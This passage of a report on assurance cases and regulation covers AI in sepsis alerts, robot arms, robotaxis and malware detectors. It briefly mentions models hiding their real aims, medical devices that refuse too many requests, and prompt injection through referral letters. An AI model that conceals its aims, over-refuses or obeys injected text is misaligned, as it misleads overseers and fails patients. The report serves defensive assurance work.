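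Within the system's operating limits, engineers identify hazardous scenarios, define how the system must behave to control them, and set requirements for its parts based on that behaviour. AMLAS then covers the learned parts. Outside the limits, engineers must show that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely and keeps risk as low as it can. A SACE case for the Cruise robotaxi would have needed evidence that pulling over was safe when somebody might be under the vehicle.

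SACE does not cover groups of cooperating robots or safety management after deployment, and it takes its definition of "sufficiently safe" from elsewhere. The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument places an ethical argument above the system's safety case. The ethical argument must show that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. For example, a robot that helps people dress has to monitor them while they are partly undressed, so a camera that makes it safer also reduces their privacy. One or more system arguments come below the ethical argument, and arguments about the models support them. Arguments about models with a fixed purpose follow AMLAS, and general-purpose models have a separate branch.

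UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, starts from the finished product. The maker of a driverless vehicle chooses its own design and methods, but writes a safety case covering a long list of topics. Koopman, who led the drafting, and his colleagues included many known hazards and pitfalls as prompts. UL 4600 is more useful than the York methods for finding omissions, but less useful for constructing an argument.

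### One branch for a sepsis alert

In a hospital, an assurance case should start with harm to patients. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards for the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. Paterson and colleagues report that setting the project's scope and requirements was a significant challenge because sepsis and its treatment are so uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the program could contribute to them.

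The hazards of a sepsis alert include missed patients and too many false alarms. The made-up branch below covers missed or late treatment on adult medical and surgical wards. Here the hospital defines "acceptably safe" to mean that patients with sepsis receive antibiotics no later than they did before the alert was introduced.

| | Claim | Evidence | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | The alert catches at least 60% of cases on both kinds of ward, and staff will notice a decline | A test on 400 recent cases, weekly alert counts and quarterly record reviews | Only 40 of the cases came from surgical wards |
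| Specification failure | Alerts bring earlier treatment to patients whom staff would otherwise treat late | Treatment times from a trial that introduces the alert ward by ward in random order | The trial counts only patients whom somebody recognised as having sepsis |
| Adversarial inputs | Nobody outside the care team can change a score | A threat model, access controls and attempts by security staff to alter a score | The supplier's next version also reads referral letters |

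Suppose the alert catches 264 of the 400 cases, or 66%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. That seems to support the claim. But only 40 of the cases were surgical, and the alert caught 26 of them, or 65%, with a margin of about 15 points, so the true rate for surgical cases could be as low as 50%. The hospital can respond to this rebuttal by collecting more surgical cases or by changing the operating limits to restrict the alert to medical wards, where it caught 238 of 360.

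The hospital's own randomised trial is better evidence for the second claim than published research. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of TREWS, another sepsis alert, that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. This is encouraging, but TREWS is a different product, and clinicians chose which alerts to act on. Understaffed wards, for instance, might both respond late and have worse outcomes for other reasons. Randomisation in the hospital's trial deals with this problem. To answer the rebuttal in the table, specialists also need to review a sample of patients who had neither an alert nor a sepsis diagnosis.

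*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives fluid loss that cannot be measured as an example of a fact that never reaches the patient's record. A program that cannot account for this loss may recommend more fluid for a patient who the clinician can see already has too much. If the supplier adds treatment advice to the alert, the hospital therefore needs to add a branch to the assurance case for that hazard.

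The claim about adversarial inputs is fairly easy to support while the alert uses only laboratory results and nurses' measurements. It fails if a new version uses a language model to read letters from outside the hospital, because a letter could contain a prompt injection. The assurance case should name the software version and its inputs, and the hospital's contract should require notice before either changes.

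### What changes for a malware detector and a robot

For a malware detector, the branch on adversarial inputs becomes the largest. Its claims need a threat model and an expiry date. One might be that the detector resists a stated set of file changes until the next weekly update. The obvious rebuttal is that an attacker will use a change outside the tested set. The branch also needs a claim about recovery, for example that the vendor can block a newly discovered evasion within a day. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) identifies an opportunity for carmakers to apply their experience of safety cases to security, but reports a notable lack of quality checks in the literature on security cases.

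For a robot, the case can rest partly on a simpler device, such as a laser scanner that stops the arm. The robot's engineers then have to show that the scanner works when the camera model fails. Assuring even one component takes considerable work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to the pedestrian detector of an emergency braking system and notes that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

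### How much evidence a number needs

Many claims in a case concern a failure rate. The figure of about 3,000 clean tests for Waymo's freeway and school-bus repairs comes from a short calculation. Suppose that the system fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

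(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. If people come near a robot 1,000 times a day, this record is still compatible with about three failures a day.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher, its maker needs about

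3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Waymo's fleet, at two million miles a week, would take a little over two and a half years. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles, and a software update would, strictly speaking, restart the count.

Repeating a test does not always add a trial. If testers replay 100 recorded scenes ten times each and the software gives the same answers every time, they still have only 100 trials and a bound of 3%. Testers must also be able to recognise a failure. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, points out that AI applications generally have no full specification of what they should do, which limits what testing can achieve.

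The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 trials took place by day and ten at night, with no failures. The ten night trials give an upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate at night (the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few trials). If the robot later works half its hours at night, its overall failure rate could be as high as 13%, more than forty times the original bound. A system that keeps learning in use is even harder to assure, because its owner would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe. Adelard considers this infeasible in most cases.

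A bound on the failure rate from random trials can be correct but almost useless against an attacker. If a detector misclassifies one input in a million, 1,000 random trials will almost certainly include no failures, but an attacker can search for such an input and reuse it. A thousand failed attacks by skilled testers are better evidence, but only about attackers with similar methods, knowledge and patience.

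Engineers can sometimes reduce the testing they need by splitting a claim into parts. Suppose a robot is allowed to hit somebody in at most one of every 100 million approaches. Testing this directly takes about 300 million approaches without a collision. If a collision requires both the camera model and the laser scanner to fail, and their failures are independent, it is enough to show that each fails in fewer than one approach in 10,000. That takes about 30,000 approaches without a failure for each. Engineers also need evidence that the failures are independent, because dust or fog might blind both sensors.

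### Objections to assurance cases

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. She recommended that they look for ways it is unsafe instead.

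Habli and colleagues accept that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise, but argue that its main value is making people think about risk continually and openly. They are describing a safety case done well, while Leveson objects to what people tend to do in practice. A more practical answer is to have someone write the rebuttals who gains nothing from approval and can delay it. In the sepsis example, such a person would have noticed the 40 surgical cases.

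Confidence in the whole case is also hard to calculate. If a case depends on 20 claims that are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 36% when the doubts are independent and 95% when every doubt has the same cause. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence and showed that the methods can give implausible results. GSN's separate confidence arguments avoid a single score and let a reviewer examine the weakest claim directly, but the reviewer must still judge how much doubt is acceptable.

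An assurance case also goes out of date. Lee and colleagues note that many AI products depend on another company's model, which can change without notice and invalidate the evidence. New hazards can also appear when the model stays the same. Paterson and colleagues describe a prostate-cancer system whose users found that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The original hazard analysis had missed this, so the developers reopened it. Owners can prepare by linking each claim to a monitor and to the changes that would invalidate it. For example, a hospital that installs new laboratory equipment should suspend its claim about a sepsis alert's sensitivity until it has repeated the test.

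The evidence that assurance cases improve safety is weak. Habli and colleagues, who advocate them, acknowledge that organisations adopt them because they seem sensible, not because anyone has conclusively shown that they work. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) is a study of professionals' views, which can show whether the method is usable but not whether it prevents accidents. The applications of AMLAS have the same limit. A more informative study would give similar teams the same flawed system, have only some of them write a case, and count the flaws each team found.

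### The dispute over frontier AI models

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also include safety cases in their safety frameworks for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute has developed templates. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that this work uses the term "safety case" without following enough of the established practice.

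Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of these cases. In most of them, developers argue shortly before release that a model is safe because testers did not find dangerous abilities. Aircraft makers also test their products, but they base the case for safety on the engineering decisions they made throughout development. Feakins and colleagues want the same for AI, with evidence from the choice of training data through to the model's retirement. They also criticise details, such as a template that gives no argument linking test evidence to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack".

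Lee and colleagues argue for departing from classical safety cases, which assume that engineers specify a system's behaviour and know how it can fail. Developers discover many of a frontier model's abilities only after training it, so its safety case has to rely more on tests of those abilities than a car's does on crash tests. The model's safety case should still cover earlier decisions. For example, a developer can record whether it removed material about biological weapons from the training data, what that achieved and what risk remained.

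Feakins and colleagues have good grounds for criticising papers for such omissions, although they acknowledge that some of those papers briefly discuss development. They have not shown that a developer could complete the kind of case they want. Their example covers two hazards, models helping with weapons of mass destruction and models hiding their real aims, and takes its evidence from published research on various models. They also expect many quantitative methods from older industries to transfer poorly to AI.

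The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects more broadly that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. Their reply works only if the developer starts the case before training, when they can still change the model in response to an unwelcome finding.

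## What the law requires in each setting

A sepsis alert, a robot arm, a robotaxi and a malware detector fall under very different laws, but whoever is responsible for one needs to know who must approve it, what evidence to provide, what to report afterwards and who can order it to stop.

### Hospital software in the United States

The FDA regulates software with a medical purpose as a medical device, apart from some exceptions that Congress made in 2016. One exception covers software that gives clinicians recommendations whose basis they can review. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), excludes sepsis alarms from this exception because they give a specific diagnosis and support an urgent decision. Automation bias is greatest in urgent decisions because staff have little time to consider other information. Because of this bias,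 the FDA would regulate a program that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours, but it does not intend to enforce device rules against an otherwise identical program that estimates long-term risk.

By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most were classed as moderate risk and took the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device have a separate route, and high-risk devices need full approval based on clinical evidence. The 510(k) comparison is a weak check for specification failure. If the old and new products were both trained on the same poor definition of sepsis, the new one could match the old one and miss the same patients.

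In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA describes the evidence that makers should submit. Test data should be independent of the training data, for example by coming from different hospitals. Makers should report results with confidence intervals, broken down by patient group, site and equipment. They should also explain how experts determined the correct answers, which lets reviewers question those answers. The FDA also warns about models that learn shortcuts, such as relying on a ruler that appears only in photographs of cancerous skin. If hospitals can choose the alert threshold, the maker should explain when each setting is appropriate. This would be useful for a product like Epic's newer sepsis model, which needs different thresholds at different hospitals.

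The FDA also wants makers to plan for monitoring because performance "may change or degrade over time", as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. This guidance is not binding, and it was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

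The rules on attacks are firmer. Since 2023, the law has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to keep them secure and to plan how they will find and fix vulnerabilities after sale. This clearly covers a software flaw that lets an intruder change a score, but it is less clear how much testing the law requires against an altered X-ray that arrives through the normal route.

A maker generally has 30 days to report to the FDA a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. These duties work better for a broken infusion pump than for a sepsis alert, because a patient whose sepsis the alert missed looks like any other patient diagnosed late. The FDA can order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious harm, and a hospital can switch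 off its own alert at any time.

It is unclear whether the FDA has enough power over how AI devices perform after they are sold. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has ordered the agency to report what changes to its powers it needs. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that in October 2026 a senator released a draft bill that would give the agency new authority over AI. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

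### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI is harder to review because users can ask it almost anything and its answers vary. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The agency says the paper is not draft guidance and does not change its policy.

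The paper ranks risk along two axes: how independently the device acts and how much harm could follow if someone relies on a wrong output. The levels of independence are offering information, directing the user, acting under a clinician's supervision and acting alone. The examples below are from Innolitics' account, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
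|---|---|---|
| Advises the user | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" to advice does not make it less directive. Devices for patients may rank as higher risk than those for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake.

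Before sale, the maker would test the finished product on up to ten kinds of ability, depending on its use and risk. Some of these tests directly concern distribution shift, such as those that check whether answers stay consistent when users reword their questions and whether they are equally good for speakers of different dialects. Another covers prompt injection. A device can also fail these tests by refusing too many requests or sending too many people to hospital, which would show that its specification rewards only caution. The maker would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, using anything from past patient records to a prospective clinical study. One option is to run the device silently alongside normal care, as researchers did with Epic's model in Boston.

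Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the paper, whose most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get clearance, supports this exchange because monitoring can catch failures that no earlier test would have predicted, and because large studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything.

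Monitoring finds such failures, but patients are at risk until it does. Suppose a device gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations and holds 1,000 conversations a day. About three patients will receive dangerous advice in the first 30 days. If clinicians review a random 1% of conversations, they have only about a 3% chance of seeing any of those three. Relying on monitoring therefore makes sense for advice about poison ivy, but not for advice about chest pain unless the monitoring is much more intensive.

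The grid is also incomplete. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not linked positions on it to the existing device classes or to specific amounts of evidence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) adds that two companies could place similar products differently, and that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of reducing risk. The Chamber represents device makers, but the objective criteria and worked examples it requests would also help reviewers and hospitals. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the ideas for controlling devices after sale may require new legal powers.

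Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device. The Congressional Research Service found none as of June 2026, while Innolitics cites UpDoc, a product that contains a language model and was cleared by the agency in December 2025. The two sources may define a generative AI device differently. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational model wrapped around a fixed clinical protocol, so the model does not decide on treatment by itself.

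### Medical devices in the EU and the UK

Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A sepsis alert would probably be in class IIb or III. For all three classes, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments.

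Under the EU Medical Device Regulation, the maker of medical software must provide a clinical evaluation and show that the software is reliable and secure for its intended use. The regulation has no separate test for distribution shift, but the EU AI Act adds requirements on data and robustness. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the device rules, including those for classifying software.

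Makers must report a death within 10 days, a serious threat to public health within two days and most other serious incidents within 15 days. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. This second duty is closer to drift monitoring than the American duty to report individual injuries, but it depends on somebody recognising and recording the incidents. National authorities can restrict or withdraw a device, and the notified body can suspend its certificate.

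Great Britain's rules are based on an older EU directive that puts much medical software in the lowest risk class, where makers assess their own products. The regulator, the MHRA, plans to move many of these products into higher classes. It tightened the rules on monitoring and incident reporting in June 2025, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare. Through its AI Airlock programme, companies and the MHRA work out together how to produce evidence for difficult products. British and American officials were still discussing frameworks for generative AI in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

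Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US are all moving oversight from approval to real-world use, and warns that patients will benefit only if somebody enforces and pays for monitoring. That will be difficult, because Owens and colleagues found that monitoring at American hospitals was poorly resourced.

### Robot arms

In the EU, a new Machinery Regulation replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027. Most makers will still assess their own machines, but a maker will need an outside assessor, called a notified body, if a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A robot arm that chooses its movements with a vision-language-action model but stops when a laser scanner detects a person can probably avoid outside assessment. An arm that relies on a learned camera model to detect people may need it. It is unclear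 whether the wording covers a model that stops learning before sale.

This gives companies a legal reason to keep learned models out of safety functions. Doing so is usually also good engineering, although a scanner protects people only from collisions.

The maker's risk assessment has to cover foreseeable misuse and how the machine's behaviour may change as it learns. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and the machine must keep a record of safety software versions for five years. A 2026 amendment moved the AI Act's technical requirements for machines into the machinery rules, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Until suitable machinery standards exist, makers can use standards written for the AI Act. Companies may therefore have to meet general safety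 requirements for up to a year and a half without detailed rules on how to test a learned model.

Makers usually show that an industrial robot is safe by following ISO 10218, the main safety standard for such robots, which is voluntary. One part covers the robot and the other covers its installation in a workplace. The 2025 edition includes rules for robots that work close to people and adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety.

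Standards of this kind were written mainly to deal with equipment faults. Robot safety functions have commonly had to reach "performance level d", which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A camera model that misses a person once every ten days, as in the earlier example, fails more than 4,000 times as often. The performance level mainly concerns faults in the control system, so a camera whose electronics work properly could meet it and still miss people. Buyers should therefore also ask for the measured miss rate.

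If a machine turns out to be dangerous, its maker must correct it and inform the national authorities, which can restrict or withdraw it. In the United States, no agency approves a robot arm before use. Employers must report a worker's death to the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, within eight hours, and an amputation or hospital admission within 24 hours. OSHA can then investigate.

### Robotaxis

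American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve a model before sale. The standards cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but none sets a minimum level of performance for automated driving software. The maker of a robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can therefore comply without giving the federal government any evidence on distribution shift, specification failure or adversarial inputs. States can add requirements, and California requires permits for testing and for commercial service.

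Federal oversight begins mainly after something goes wrong. NHTSA's standing order, as amended in June 2025, requires companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving within five days. A maker that identifies a safety defect has five working days to report it and must then provide a remedy. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. A recall does not necessarily take vehicles off the road. Waymo, for example, kept operating on city streets during its recall over freeway construction zones. California can act faster by suspending or restricting a permit.

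Countries that apply United Nations vehicle regulations, including EU members, Britain and Japan, instead require an authority to approve each type of vehicle. A UN working party agreed the text of a regulation on automated driving in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body for adoption in June. The regulation requires a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The authority also audits how the company manages safety, tests the vehicle and receives reports on its performance in use. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind these approvals, so an American robotaxi company does not need such approval at home.

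Two voluntary standards can help with the safety case. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, because the specification is inadequate or the sensors and software cannot cope with the conditions. Engineers who follow it try to reduce both known and unknown dangerous scenarios, for instance by testing in varied conditions to discover more of the unknown ones. Cruise's pull-over rule would be a clear case for this analysis. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including its training data, testing and monitoring.

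ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to other standards, such as ISO/SAE 21434 on vehicle cybersecurity. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity part of vehicle approval in countries that apply it. The regulation is better suited to attacks that break into the car's computers than to stickers on a stop sign, which involve no intrusion. A company's safety and security teams can easily both overlook attacks like the stickers, so its safety case should name who is responsible for them.

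### Malware detectors

A company can usually sell a malware detector without showing any regulator how much malware it catches. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act will regulate the product's own security from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect it from unauthorised access and provide security updates. The act also covers connected robot arms, but not medical devices or vehicles that have their own cybersecurity rules.

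The act classes antivirus software as an "important" product because it has such deep access to a computer that an attacker who takes it over can do great damage. The maker can carry out the conformity assessment itself if it fully follows recognised European standards; otherwise an outside body must be involved. Intrusion detectors are in a higher class and need outside assessment or European certification. A product could pass these checks and still detect malware badly.

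Since 11 September 2026, makers who learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product have had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It is unclear when an evasion counts as a vulnerability. Reporting every missed file would be pointless, since detectors miss some malware every day. But if somebody found a short string of bytes that made a detector pass any file, the flaw would be as serious as an ordinary software bug, and the maker would be wise to report it.

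The AI Act adds few requirements for most malware detectors. Its strictest rules cover AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, but under a recital, components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components. This exclusion seems reasonable for a detector that only warns staff, but is harder to justify for one that automatically shuts down a hospital's computers, since a false alarm could delay treatment.

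The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and the Cyber Resilience Act has a similar exclusion. If a vendor sells a detector to both hospitals and an intelligence service, the rules still apply for its civilian customers.

Buyers therefore depend on contracts, independent laboratories and voluntary standards. Laboratories such as AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives measure detection and false alarms, and the industry body AMTSO publishes a standard for fair testing. ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework help organisations manage security risks but do not certify a detector's accuracy. NIST's taxonomy of attacks can help buyers decide what to test.

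American authorities can still act against false advertising. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, which makes AI security scanners, of exaggerating how well its product detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. The settlement allowed some schools to cancel their contracts. Governments can also ban a product for reasons unrelated to how well it works. The US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software that same year because of the company's ties to Russia.

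### The requirements compared

The "evidence" column covers what the law or the regulator's guidance asks for on distribution shift, specification and attack.

| System | Approval before use | Evidence | Reports afterwards | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert, US | FDA | Independent sites, subgroups and how experts set the correct answers (draft guidance); security plan (law) | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA, hospital |
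| Sepsis alert, EU | Notified body | Clinical evaluation, reliability and security | Serious incidents and rising trends | National authorities, hospital |
| Robot arm, EU from 2027 | Maker, or a notified body for some learned safety functions | Risk assessment and protection from tampering; detailed AI rules due by August 2028 | Risks found after sale | National authorities, employer |
| Robotaxi, US | Maker certifies the vehicle; some states require permits | No federal test of driving software | Crashes and defects | NHTSA through recalls, states through permits |
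| Robotaxi, UN regulation | Approval authority | Safety case, audit, tests and cybersecurity | Performance and safety incidents in use | Approval authority |
| Malware detector, EU | Maker or outside body, from December 2027 | Product security, not detection accuracy | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | National authorities, customer |
| Malware detector, US | Nobody | Usually none; advertising must be truthful | No general duty to report missed malware | Customer; government in special cases |

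## Whether one assurance framework can cover all three

Hospitals, security companies and robot makers face the same three kinds of failure but are subject to different laws. People who call for a single AI framework may mean a common vocabulary and process, a common set of legal duties, or a common threshold of acceptable risk. Each proposal needs its own argument, because a company can describe its tests in the same terms as others without accepting the same error rate.

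### A common vocabulary and process

The argument for a common process has three premises.

1. The same failures occur in every field. A sepsis model trained on clinicians' diagnoses and a malware detector trained on antivirus votes both learn to miss what their labels miss.
2. The same methods can find them. A CUSUM chart works the same way for a hospital's weekly alert rate as for a robot's daily emergency stops.
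3. Suppliers sell one model into many fields. The same language model might summarise referral letters, read security logs and turn instructions into a robot's movements. If somebody finds a prompt injection that works on it, all three customers need a warning they can understand.

The premise about methods is only partly true, because random trials are poor evidence of how a system will perform against an attacker. A common process therefore has to establish early whether the system faces an attacker and base the choice of tests on the answer.

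Two general schemes already exist. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and how they correct problems. Outside auditors can certify that a company follows it. Neither scheme sets a maximum error rate, and NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. A supplier could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still sell an alert that misses most patients with sepsis, because the certificate is evidence only that someone at the company is responsible for finding such failures.

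Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026) proposes a common format for evidence, the Composable Assurance Framework. Each test result is stored as a machine-readable record containing the property tested, a plain description, the measure, its value, a link to the evidence, and the test conditions. One example records 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, under a named attack. A hospital could see from the test conditions that this result is irrelevant to chest X-rays.

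When developers combine parts of a system, rules combine the records. In Zhao's main example, a chatbot draws on 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 95%. Its developers add 2,000 documents from a less reliable source, with an accuracy of 80%, and the framework calculates

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

This is correct for the collection but may be wrong for its users. If half of their questions concern the new documents, the relevant figure is 87.5%. Another rule assigns a pair of models that vote together the lower of their two robustness scores, so 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.6. The pair can do worse than that, although Zhao calls the rule conservative. Two voters tie whenever they disagree, so if the models fail on different inputs and every tie goes the wrong way, the pair is right only 40% of the time. Automatic rules like these can turn sound evidence into an unsound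 claim, so each needs its own justification.

The framework keeps the records separate from the limits that trigger action, which makes it easier to share. In the example, engineers get an alert if more than 3% of live answers contain factual errors, and the software restores the previous version if more than 4% do. A hospital could keep the same kind of record and choose other limits, but it should be more careful about copying the automatic return to an earlier version. Zhao supposes that errors rose to 5% because users had started asking about topics that the documents covered poorly, and an older version would probably handle those topics no better.

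Zhao tested the framework only on this chatbot and presents the study as a proof of concept. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) is broader but less detailed. It merges principles for assuring human organisations, software and AI into 20 precepts, which experienced practitioners reviewed in a workshop. Some principles for human organisations carried over to AI more directly than principles for software did. That fits the Uber crash in Tempe, where poor supervision of the operator mattered as much as the code. The workshop tested whether practitioners found the precepts sensible, so it provides no evidence that following them prevents accidents.

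### A common set of legal duties

The argument for common duties is that a patient and a warehouse worker both deserve protection from software that fails in unfamiliar conditions. Legislators wrote most product laws before learned software was common, so those laws have gaps. A general law can fill them in every sector at once, including sectors where nobody has yet thought about AI.

Opponents accept that people deserve protection but disagree about how to provide it. Legislators can also fill a gap by amending the product law, and officials who know hospitals or machines may do this better than officials who know AI in general. Two laws covering one product can require two sets of documents and two assessments.

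The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the largest test of a general law so far. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as hiring. They also include AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the law covering that product requires an outside assessment. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documents and automatic logs, provide instructions and allow for human oversight. After sale, they must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

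Article 15 of the act requires a high-risk system to reach "appropriate" levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain them throughout its life. The maker must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The system must cope as well as possible with errors and faults in itself and its surroundings, for example by having a backup. If it keeps learning, the maker must limit the risk that biased outputs become its future inputs. Makers must also defend against tampered training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

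These requirements fit distribution shift and adversarial inputs, but Article 15 hardly addresses specification failure, since a sepsis model can predict a bad label very accurately. Article 10 comes closer because it requires developers to state their assumptions about what their data measure. An assessor could use it to challenge a definition of sepsis or the choice of medical costs as a stand-in for medical need.

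"Appropriate" is too vague to test against, so makers depend on harmonised standards, which are standards the EU has formally recognised. If a product conforms to one, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission asked in May 2023 for standards on high-risk systems, due by April 2025. The European standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The first standard, which covers quality management in companies that provide AI, appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

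The standard for managing a company may have come first because sectors can agree on it more easily than on a test of robustness. But one standard is weak evidence for that explanation, and another possible reason is that the standards bodies could build on existing work in quality management.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

Delays to the standards were one reason for the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 in the Official Journal, although summaries give several dates for its adoption. It was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July.

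The amendment postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for regulated products. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly gained time. That is fair for medical devices, whose duties are largely the same as before, but less so for machinery, where the amendment changed which law applies.

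Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. For laws in Section A, the act's high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the product law. For laws in Section B, very little of the act applies directly, and the EU has to write equivalent requirements into the product laws. The amendment moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B and left medical devices in Section A.

| System | Position under the AI Act since July 2026 |
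|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | High-risk duties apply directly from August 2028, as well as device law |
| Robot arm with a learned safety function | Equivalent duties to come through machinery law by August 2028 |
| Robotaxi | Equivalent duties to come through vehicle law, as before |
| Malware detector | Usually not high-risk |

So the most ambitious general AI law in the world will impose its high-risk duties directly on only one of these four systems.

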